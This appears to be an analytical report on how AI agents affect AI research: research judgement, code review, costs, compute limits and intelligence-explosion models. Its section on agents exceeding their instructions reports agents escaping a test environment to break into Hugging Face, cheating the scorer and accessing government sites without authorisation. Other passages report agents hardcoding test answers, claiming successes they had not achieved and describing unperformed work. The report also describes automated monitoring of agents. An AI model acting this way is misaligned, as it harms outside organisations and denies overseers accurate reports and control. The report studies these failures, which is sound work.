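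Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because a model's results on different tasks often differed by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 was therefore probably more efficient than the best experts, but by an uncertain margin. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results relative to the experts', ignoring computing time, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Newer models reach a good result much sooner than older ones, while the best result they can reach has improved more slowly.

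The models also didn't invent much. A language model compared 540 of their final submissions with the research literature and found none with a new component. Most either tuned a known method or combined several. However, the experts' submissions had no new components either, so the models did no worse than people in this respect. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time and computing power for models or experts to invent something that beats a good combination of known methods.

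The experts were better at judging whether a result was more than chance. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

Anthropic tested the same kind of choice in its researchers' daily work. It collected 129 cases from Claude Code sessions between January and March 2026 in which a researcher took a detour that held up the investigation. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The judge preferred the suggestions of Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) 51% of the time and those of Claude Mythos Preview (April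 2026) 64% of the time.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so this result doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

We can use both results to estimate how a model would do overall. If one decision in five is a detour, a model that wins 64% of those and 20% of the rest wins about 29% of all decisions. It would win half only if more than two thirds of decisions were detours. This estimate is rough, because neither set of moments is a random sample and nobody carried out the models' suggestions to see whether they worked. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because every model was tested on the same 129 moments.

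### Judging whole proposals

The next step towards strategic taste is judging which of two research projects is better before anyone has run either. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. No program can score such a choice, so the right answer was whichever proposal experienced safety researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing.

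The test has so few pairs that each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is too large to rank the models reliably. Almost all of them scored too close to 50% to rule out guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models at general agent work, so what made them good at that work doesn't seem to have helped them much on this test.

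People find the task hard as well. The researchers who supplied the answers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. They agreed only 53% of the time before the discussion. Afterward, they agreed 68% of the time, counting only scores they felt strongly confident about. Agreement reached 77% only because Baig and colleagues also dropped pairs of proposals whose scores were less than two points apart. Even then, the test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would succeed.

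A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers could discuss and revise their judgements, while the models could not. The reply was that this was true, but that varying how long the models reason would be a more principled way to give them a comparable chance. The objection seems fair about the size of the gap between researchers and models, but it doesn't explain why being better at other tasks seems to have helped models so little on this one, since none of them could discuss their answers.

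Part of the difficulty may be a specific bias. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. If those are part of the 92, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18, in which both proposals answered the same question. That is far worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing such pairs pay too much attention to how closely each proposal answers the question. A researcher might prefer the proposal that strays from the question but would teach the field more. A bias like this may be easier to correct than a general lack of judgement.

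*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist and found a similar pattern. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

### Where OpenAI's ideas came from

OpenAI asked its researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind its two latest models. One of these, GPT-6 Astra, was released in September 2026. Researchers who worked on its pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every idea they considered central, Infobae reports. Models had helped to implement those ideas.

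For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. But researchers in safety monitoring and in post-training, which shapes how a finished model behaves, credited people with every idea they named for both models.

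These accounts are rare evidence about real choices at an AI company. But after a long conversation, it is hard to tell who deserves credit for an idea, and people may remember their own part best. Researchers must also have had many of the ideas while working with weaker agents, months before the models came out. And agents rarely had the chance to choose a direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that people at OpenAI still set priorities and assess results.

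OpenAI's researchers generally think they are still better than agents at choosing promising directions. Some complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone builds on it. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, one pretraining researcher was sure they had a better sense than agents of which ideas deserve attention, but not at all sure that this would last.

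### Does judgement depend on the score?

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be one more ability that AI systems lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. Another explanation for the results so far is that agents succeed only where someone else has defined success. If that were the whole explanation, then on tasks without a score, agents should do badly and newer models should do little better than older ones.

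Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by hiding the score on four of their tasks. The models knew that their work would be scored, but not how, and had to judge their own progress.

| Model | Compute multiplier, score visible | Compute multiplier, score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Hiding the score cut both multipliers by more than half, although neither drop is statistically significant with only four tasks. The experts could see the score, so the right-hand column understates how well the models would compare with people who couldn't. Opus 5.0 was still about nine times as efficient as Opus 4.5 without a visible score, and eight times with one, so tactical judgement has improved even without that feedback.

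The two models also differed in how they built their own tests to make up for the missing score. Opus 4.5 mostly took its tests from its training data, and those tests often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. Deciding what to measure is part of research judgement, and Opus 5.0 did it more sensibly.

But someone had still defined the goal, and the wrong measure can spoil a project. In the August study, agents that worked towards a single benchmark found methods that failed to generalise. The successful runs used three to five benchmarks for each failure. Chen and colleagues had chosen these benchmarks to measure the failure in different ways, and had checked them by hand. The agents' success therefore depended partly on human judgement about what to measure.

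In achieving their gains, the agents also seem to have made the models worse at following instructions, an ability the rules didn't protect. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that caused a statistically significant loss of general ability. Each winning method passed this check, yet the models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in half of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but a drop in all ten cases probably isn't. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, reports a related problem in which agents told to raise a score often misunderstood its purpose and sometimes cheated.

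Agents have more trouble when nothing scores their work automatically. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science, Inc. Russia reports. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions set for its problem. About 114 failed a check of scientific integrity, most often because the system described work it hadn't done. In 21 cases, the system narrowed the problem without saying so. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers, and scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time, so the exact numbers are uncertain. It also judged its own papers and found 11 of the 15 free of violations, more than for any other system.

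*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that such errors could mislead researchers about whether an AI system is safe, even if no agent intends to deceive anyone. Using more agents may not help much, because agents built on the same model share training data and methods. If one overlooks a flaw in an experiment, the others are likely to overlook it too, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

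The evidence favours Anthropic's suggestion that models acquire judgement like any other skill when it comes to tactical taste, but not yet for strategic taste, since almost all models, including some of the strongest, judged proposals little better than chance. One likely reason is that strategic taste is harder to train. An experiment on one chip gives a result within hours, and a company can reward a model for choosing it well. It may take months to show whether a research direction was worthwhile, and nobody learns what the rejected directions would have produced. Companies could train models on experts' opinions instead, but experts agree with one another only 53% of the time before discussion, so their opinions would be a very noisy training signal.

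## What keeps people from handing over more?

Agents' weak research judgement is one reason people don't hand over more work. People also need time to check an agent's work, money to pay for it, and confidence that the agent will do what they asked and nothing they have forbidden. Review seems to be the biggest constraint at ordinary software firms, while security has recently slowed OpenAI more.

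### More code than people can read

Suppose a team writes 40 changes a week and has time to review 40. If agents raise its output to 50, ten more changes join the review queue each week, and after eight weeks the team is two weeks behind on review. It can let the queue grow, read less carefully or merge some changes unread.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publisher LeadDev. Half said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells automated code review and so benefits from these answers.

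Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, found similar pressure at a large software company, where they interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590. Reviewers faced more and larger pull requests, from authors who sometimes took too little responsibility for them. Of 322 developers who compared how they reviewed code before and after AI, 71% said they now focused more on higher-level concerns such as design, and 56% said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. AI can fix many small faults before review, but the questions left for people often take longer to resolve.

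In automated review, an agent checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before anyone merges it. Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught a third of a sample of past claude.ai bugs that the company's engineers had missed, so it adds something to human review. The other two thirds would still have reached users. Because the sample contains no bugs that people did catch, it can't show whether an agent could replace human reviewers. The tool's value also depends on how many false alarms it raises, because someone has to investigate each one.

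Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume, possibly because the most overloaded reviewers are the most likely to try it. AI reviews may also lack independence. In the LeadDev survey, 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code the same agents had written. An agent that misunderstood the request while writing the code may misunderstand it again while reviewing it.

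Developers in the Newman study gave the highest ratings to management support for review and to moving more of the review work to the people who submit changes. For example, a company could require them to have an AI reviewer check their changes, and to fix what it finds, before asking a colleague to look. The person who saved time by using an agent then does more of the checking. Some companies go much further, such as StrongDM, a security software company that instructs its agents that people must not review code. The Debian operating system project, by contrast, requires human review of every pull request.

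Extra code is worth little if the human work around it doesn't keep up. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort in producing software. This number measures how easily one can stand in for the other. It is zero if they are useful only in fixed proportions, and higher if one can readily replace the other. If AI's contribution *A* and human effort *H* both start at 1 and count equally, a standard formula with this elasticity is

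output = (½*A*^−3 + ½*H*^−3)^(−1/3)

Doubling AI input (*A*) while human input (*H*) stays the same raises output by 21%, and unlimited AI input raises it by only 26%. These percentages are only illustrative, because the equal weights are an assumption. Agents could also raise the 26% limit by taking over reviewing and release work, which would reduce the human effort each change needs.

### Getting what you asked for

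*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents deliver what a customer asks for or something that only appears to comply. Its 25 jobs involved building or improving another AI agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. In 20 of the jobs, the coding agent received written requirements and two example cases. The study then tested the finished product from each of these jobs on six hidden cases, which included requirements that the examples didn't cover.

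| Job | Number of jobs | Best average result |
|---|---|---|
| Build an agent from scratch | 10 | 19.1 out of 100 |
| Add features to an existing agent | 10 | 31.6 out of 100 |
| Raise a working agent's score | 5 | 4.7% of the gap to a perfect score closed |

The products often looked much better than they were. In 11 attempts to build an agent from scratch, the finished product scored at least 90 on the visible examples, but these products averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One coding agent had written its solutions to the two examples into the code. In another job, the coding agent extended a documentation tool called OpenWiki. The extended tool ran without errors and reported its work as complete, but it left four of the five required kinds of output empty in every hidden case.

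Reading the code may not reveal such failures. Wang and colleagues had a language model grade the source code of the products built from scratch. With the weakest model's work excluded, the code of products that scored zero on the hidden cases got an average grade of 44.2, compared with 45.8 for the others. A human reviewer might have noticed more, but these results suggest that a customer should run the product on new cases before trusting it. The coding agents' own reports were more reliable than these grades, but still not reliable enough, since six of 42 final reports on products built from scratch claimed successes that the agents' own records contradicted. None of the reports that admitted partial failure did this.

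The low scores probably overstate how hard it is to delegate such work. Many products built from scratch crashed or ran out of time, and a customer would notice this at once and send them back. The strongest OpenAI model in the main comparison was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is older than GPT-6 Astra. Results also varied widely between attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol did one job three times under the same conditions and scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. A customer with good tests could therefore order several versions and keep the best.

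Giving agents two examples instead of none raised the average score from zero to 34.3 on PDF translation and from 4.2 to 33.5 on making presentations. Four examples were no better than two on PDF translation and worse on presentations. Telling agents to invent their own test cases raised the PDF score from 39.2 to 48.9, but that could be chance. Customers can protect themselves by withholding some test cases until the agent has finished, though someone has to write them.

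### What agents cost outside AI companies

By October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using agents worth $2,400 a day at the prices it charges customers. Few other companies could justify that. In its NanoGPT trial, METR valued 16 hours of skilled human work at $2,500, or $1,250 for an eight-hour day. If a company spends *s* a day on agents for each employee and the employee costs *w* a day, the spending pays for itself only if the employee's work becomes worth at least 1 + *s*/*w* times as much. With *w* at $1,250, this gives:

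| Spending on agents per working day | Value uplift needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $10 | 1.01 times |
| $100 | 1.08 times |
| $600 | 1.48 times |
| $2,400 | 2.92 times |

A $200 monthly subscription comes to about $10 per working day, so almost any benefit covers it. Technical workers in METR's survey reported a median value uplift of 1.4 to 2 times, which might justify spending $600 a day on agents but not $2,400. Lower wages raise the uplift needed to justify the same spending. For an employee who costs $400 a day, spending $600 on agents requires an uplift of 2.5 times. Heavy use may produce a bigger uplift than the survey found, but the company has to pay for the agents before it finds out.

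Agents cost OpenAI less to run than they cost its customers, because it pays for chips and electricity but not for its own profit margin. It also has more to gain, since a better training method can improve a model it sells to millions of people, while most companies use an agent's work only once.

Price isn't the only barrier to heavy use. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's heaviest users spent more than ten times as much as its typical researcher. Since they all work for the same company, the gap probably has more to do with their jobs and their comfort with running many agents at once than with price.

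Cheaper models could make larger jobs affordable. In the AgentSWE tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better than both OpenAI models at building agents from scratch and tied for first at adding features. DeepSeek has generally charged much less than OpenAI. But a low price per token saves little if an employee has to spend an afternoon repairing the model's work.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

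In July 2026, OpenAI was testing in a closed environment how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to get answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models had become "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. Hugging Face's security team and its own agents detected and stopped the intrusion.

METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate environments took part in unsanctioned activity over one week. The agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests and switched off other safeguards for this test, so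 customers would not normally have had access to such agents. But the closed environment that was supposed to make up for the missing safeguards failed.

In September, OpenAI disclosed other cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation, according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the information on two of those sites, run by the US financial regulator and the Census Bureau, was public. The direct harm there was therefore probably small. The problem isn't confined to OpenAI, since Anthropic had disclosed in July that Claude gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing.

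OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in September and held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users about its work. It was better than earlier models at persisting through difficulty, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and the areas where it fell short.

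Suppose the sports club's agent needs payment records that its account can't open. It might leave the job unfinished if it gives up easily, or use another account that has access if it is too persistent. The club would want it to ask for access, but then somebody has to be there to answer. Agents that stay within their permissions may therefore need more human attention than their technical ability suggests.

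OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also uses other AI systems to monitor agents. Lightweight detectors check every token and pass suspicious activity to more thorough automated investigators, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that nothing is wrong. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the agents it covers.

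Automated monitors let people supervise far more activity than they could read, but only if the monitors can recognise bad behaviour. One important source of evidence is a model's written reasoning, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says is becoming less reliable. He expects AI progress to be "increasingly [...] bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring", Kahn reports.

### What the restrictions did to OpenAI's research

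After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 20 July it temporarily shut down a service that training runs used to execute code, and computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply. Over the next two and a half weeks, most of the computing that Astra models used went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements.

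On 7 August OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might be capable of critical cyberattacks, and moved work on it into more secure environments. In the following week, OpenAI allocated a further 59.2% less computing to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analysed. Other models received 17.2% more, which offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra had about a quarter of the total beforehand:

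| Share of the original total | Before | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25% | 10% |
| Other models | 75% | 87% |
| Total | 100% | 98% |

The second set of restrictions therefore changed which models OpenAI worked on but barely reduced the total computing in use, partly because they applied to one class of models and researchers could move to another. The July shutdown, by contrast, affected a service that many runs depended on, and researchers had fewer alternatives to it.

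However, the 85% measures computing, which is an input, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI kept 85% of the research it would have lost. Researchers may learn almost as much from an experiment on an older model as from one on Astra, or the experiment may address a question that no longer matters. The figure also leaves out the time engineers spent rebuilding systems. OpenAI said the security work had come at "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

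The restrictions slowed the training of new models much more visibly than they slowed delegation to existing ones. OpenAI's researchers kept increasing their use of agents from mid-August, soon after the second restrictions began, to October. A company can delay its next model while its researchers hand over more of their work. To slow delegation directly, it would have to restrict the agents themselves or require people to approve more of what they do.

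The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that these figures come from a company that wanted its restrictions to work. Limits on only one company could have less effect on the whole industry, because its competitors can continue the work it has paused.

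## How much could faster coding speed up AI research?

In the simplest model, coding takes half of a researcher's time, agents make it eight times faster, and nothing else changes. A project that used to take 16 hours, eight of them spent coding, now takes nine: one hour of coding and the same eight hours of other work. The researcher is therefore 16/9, or about 1.78, times as fast. In general, if *β* is the share of time that goes to coding and *g* is how many times faster coding becomes,

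speed-up = 1 / (1 − *β* + *β*/*g*)

If a task takes a researcher 16 hours, and eight of those are spent coding, then faster coding could make the researcher at most twice as fast, because the other eight hours would remain even if coding took no time. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

The calculation assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same mix of work, which is reasonable for a single project, but over a year people can change what they do. If code takes little time to write, a team can test five candidate training mixes instead of arguing about which one to try. It can also build a tool that detects failed runs early, so people spend less time reading logs. Both changes use more code to make the team's other work more productive.

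### Using code in place of other work

How much such changes help depends on how easily code can replace other work. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for how much output a set of inputs produces. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, uses this one for AI research:

*Y* = [*β* *C*^*ρ* + (1 − *β*) *W*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

*Y* is research output, *C* is the amount of code, and *W* is the amount of other work, such as planning and interpreting results. Each is a multiple of its level before AI, so all three start at 1. *β* is again the share of time that went to coding before AI. *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity between AI and human effort in producing software at 0.25. When *σ* is 0, code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions. When it is 1, the formula becomes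 *Y* = *C*^*β* *W*^(1−*β*). Above 1, plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other.

If AI speeds up only coding, and researchers then divide their time in the best possible way, their overall speed-up is

*U* = [*β* *g*^(*σ*−1) + 1 − *β*]^(1/(*σ*−1))

Setting *σ* to 0 gives Amdahl's law. With coding at half of research time and eight times as fast, other values give very different results:

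| *σ* | Research speed-up | Increase in code written |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 times | 1.78 times |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 4.2 times |
| 1 | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 2 | 4.5 times | 14 times |

Nobody has a good measurement of *σ* for AI researchers' work, so how much faster they code is only weak evidence of how much faster they do research.

### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa gets around this problem by starting from how much code people produce. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. That figure reflects both how fast they code and how much of their time they choose to spend on it. For each value of *σ*, Kwa worked out what must have happened to produce eight times as much code:

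| *σ* | Coding speed-up needed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

A researcher uplift of 2.83 means that AI helps as much as making every researcher 2.83 times as fast at everything. The uplift barely changes from row to row. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster, so only an enormous speed-up could explain the extra code, and it would free most of their coding time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough to explain the increase. The rows agree so closely partly by luck, because the effect of *σ* almost cancels out when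 code output rises about 7.4 times.

Amdahl's law can't explain an eightfold rise in the amount of code. If code is useful only in fixed proportion to other work, and coding took half of people's time, they would never want more than twice as much code as before. Either this simple model is too pessimistic or much of the new code is worth less than the old.

Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, with a best guess of about 2.5 times. Kwa assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, that researchers divide their time sensibly, and that coding used to take half of that time. Kwa also makes the cautious assumption that AI doesn't speed up any other work. If other work also became 1.3 times as fast, researchers would be about 3.2 times as productive with *σ* at 1.

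The assumption that coding took half of research time matters more than *σ* does. With *σ* at 1, uplift is 8^*β*, so if coding took a third of the time, uplift would be 2. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the middle of the range people considered reasonable, and acknowledges substantial uncertainty about it.

AI may also speed up unimportant code more than important code. In a version of the model that allows for this, Kwa gets an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7.

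Most of the objections concern the value of the extra code. One is that AI may write more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, ten programmers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person by 1.8 leaves a rise of about 4.4 times and an uplift of roughly 2. Kwa replies that AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times its old level, so wordiness can't explain most of the later rise to eight times.

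Some of the new code may also do little for research. Readers of the argument pointed out that much of Anthropic's code goes into products such as Claude Code, which help the company without necessarily helping its researchers. One engineer reported testing many more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. Another reader questioned the assumption that people divide their time sensibly. Kwa takes the eightfold rise as evidence that code is worth writing, but people could equally be writing too much of it because it is quick, enjoyable and easy to count.

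Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, combines these objections. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, engineers are producing only around 2.5 times as much real code. If coding takes up half of research time and *σ* is 1, the uplift is about 1.6. That estimate seems more credible than an uplift of 2.5, because it is close to Redwood Research's guess of 1.55 for Anthropic and to the 1.67 implied by OpenAI's staff survey.

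### Do experiments set the limit?

AI research also needs computing power for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested that the pace of research might be roughly proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Under this rule, an uplift of 2.83 makes AI research 1.77 times as fast, and an uplift of 1.6 makes it 1.3 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. Computing power for AI is roughly tripling every year, according to Kwa. Under the same rule, a tripling makes research 1.64 times as fast, which is about the same effect as an uplift of 2.5.

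Greenblatt's rule puts no upper limit on the speed-up, because it sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing at 1. If the elasticity is lower and the supply of computing is fixed, adding researchers eventually stops helping. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers an elasticity of about 0.83, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times faster.

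That limit is very sensitive to the elasticity. If labour and computing start with equal weight in the production function, the greatest possible speed-up is 2^(*σ*/(1−*σ*)):

| Elasticity between labour and computing | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | About 30 times |
| 0.9 | About 500 times |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It examines how the companies' use of computing per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. A large increase suggests that companies can readily use computing in place of people. The estimate is 2.58, high enough that computing would never impose a hard limit.

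They then counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, instead of its raw computing power. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The estimates conflict because computing got cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that the cost of running experiments near their scale rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments, as we would expect if researchers can't do without them. The right estimate depends on whether researchers need computing in general or experiments near the scale of the largest models.

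The data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and their staff counts included people who don't do research. They also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. If the true ratio was different but constant, the error would do no harm, but a changing ratio could distort both estimates. It would especially distort the second, because a constant ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

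Some people doubt that computing will be a tight limit because researchers can run smaller experiments. If a trial at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, researchers can run a thousand small trials with the computing needed for one large one. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed saving in computing only delays the limit. To escape it, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small trials. Small trials can also miss improvements that appear only in large models. One estimate is that training methods improve by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest.

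Better research judgement also reduces the computing power that research needs. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' results with less than half the computing power. On work of that kind, this is like having twice as many chips, but computing power would become the limit again unless judgement kept improving.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds that better algorithms have reduced the computing needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so a company could keep running more of them on the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, if the company uses more efficient methods to train an even more capable model, an experiment close to the new frontier takes as large a share of its computing as before. The company then gains only if experiments below the new frontier are still informative.

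History is also evidence against a very low elasticity. Computing per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude, yet neither input has made the other nearly worthless. Davidson found this a persuasive objection to the simple formula, but a weaker one if progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, which may have changed much less. Neither side of the discussion expected the limit to matter much before research became about ten times as fast.

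Limited computing therefore seems unlikely to rule out the modest gains that agents plausibly bring today, though it already makes them smaller. Predictions of a hundredfold speed-up are much less secure, because they need an elasticity above about 0.87, and nobody has measured the elasticity precisely enough to tell whether it is that high. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. A company could randomly assign its teams different amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would advance with twice as many people, twice as much computing, or both.

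### When does a gain compound?

Progress can keep accelerating only if research produces better software that does enough new research to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software, or how much AI work the chips can do, and let *R* be research effort. A standard model of innovation gives

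growth rate of *S* = *k* *R*^*λ* / *S*^*d*

Here *k* is a constant. *λ* is the return to research effort, usually less than 1 because people or AI systems working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. *d* is the rate at which ideas get harder to find as software improves. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *S*. Putting *S* in place of *R* gives

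growth rate of *S* ∝ *S*^(*λ*−*d*)

Progress accelerates if *λ* is greater than *d* and slows if *λ* is smaller. If *λ* exceeds *d* by 0.2 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the next three take 10.4, 9.1 and 7.9 months. If *λ* is 0.2 below *d*, they take 13.8, 15.8 and 18.2 months. Forethought calls sustained acceleration of this kind a software intelligence explosion.

The condition gets stricter if research also needs experiments. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, 0.55*λ* must exceed *d*, so *λ*/*d* has to be above about 1.8 instead of 1. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is below 1, a fixed supply of computing eventually caps research effort. Progress could then accelerate for a while, but it could keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

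Researchers estimate *λ*/*d* by counting how many times software efficiency has doubled for each doubling of total research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares the published estimates:

| Evidence | Central estimate of *λ*/*d* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
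| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Several areas of software (Forethought) | Not given | 1 to 4 |
| Tadepalli's estimate for AI efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models is the most relevant and the most favourable to acceleration. If labour has an exponent of 0.55, even that figure only just meets the stricter condition. All the estimates come from research done mostly by people, and AI researchers may run into diminishing returns earlier or later than people did. Counting staff as the only research input also makes the ratio look too high, because computing was growing too.

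Tadepalli drops the assumption that AI already does all the research. Progress then requires that AI take over the remaining human tasks fast enough and that the compute needed to run it fall fast enough. Any tasks left to humans limit the overall speed, as in Amdahl's law. If efficiency stops improving, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. The returns to taking over tasks and to efficiency must each be above 1, and Tadepalli estimates them at 3.45 and 1.07, respectively.

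The efficiency figure is barely high enough because AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4 times. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. That share depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose for the inputs, and the model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, so it is not the probability of an explosion.

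The estimate for taking over tasks is also uncertain. Tadepalli uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to represent the lengths of research tasks, and concludes that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. But METR's collection contains few very long tasks, and real research may have many more. With the lowest value Tadepalli considers for this estimate and everything else unchanged, the returns would still be above 1, at about 1.4.

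In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how much more useful each new model must be for research if progress is to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which puts *λ*/*d* at 1. They estimate that making software about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points to a model's score. For progress to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must also make research effort about 2.7 times as large, or roughly 15% larger for each point.

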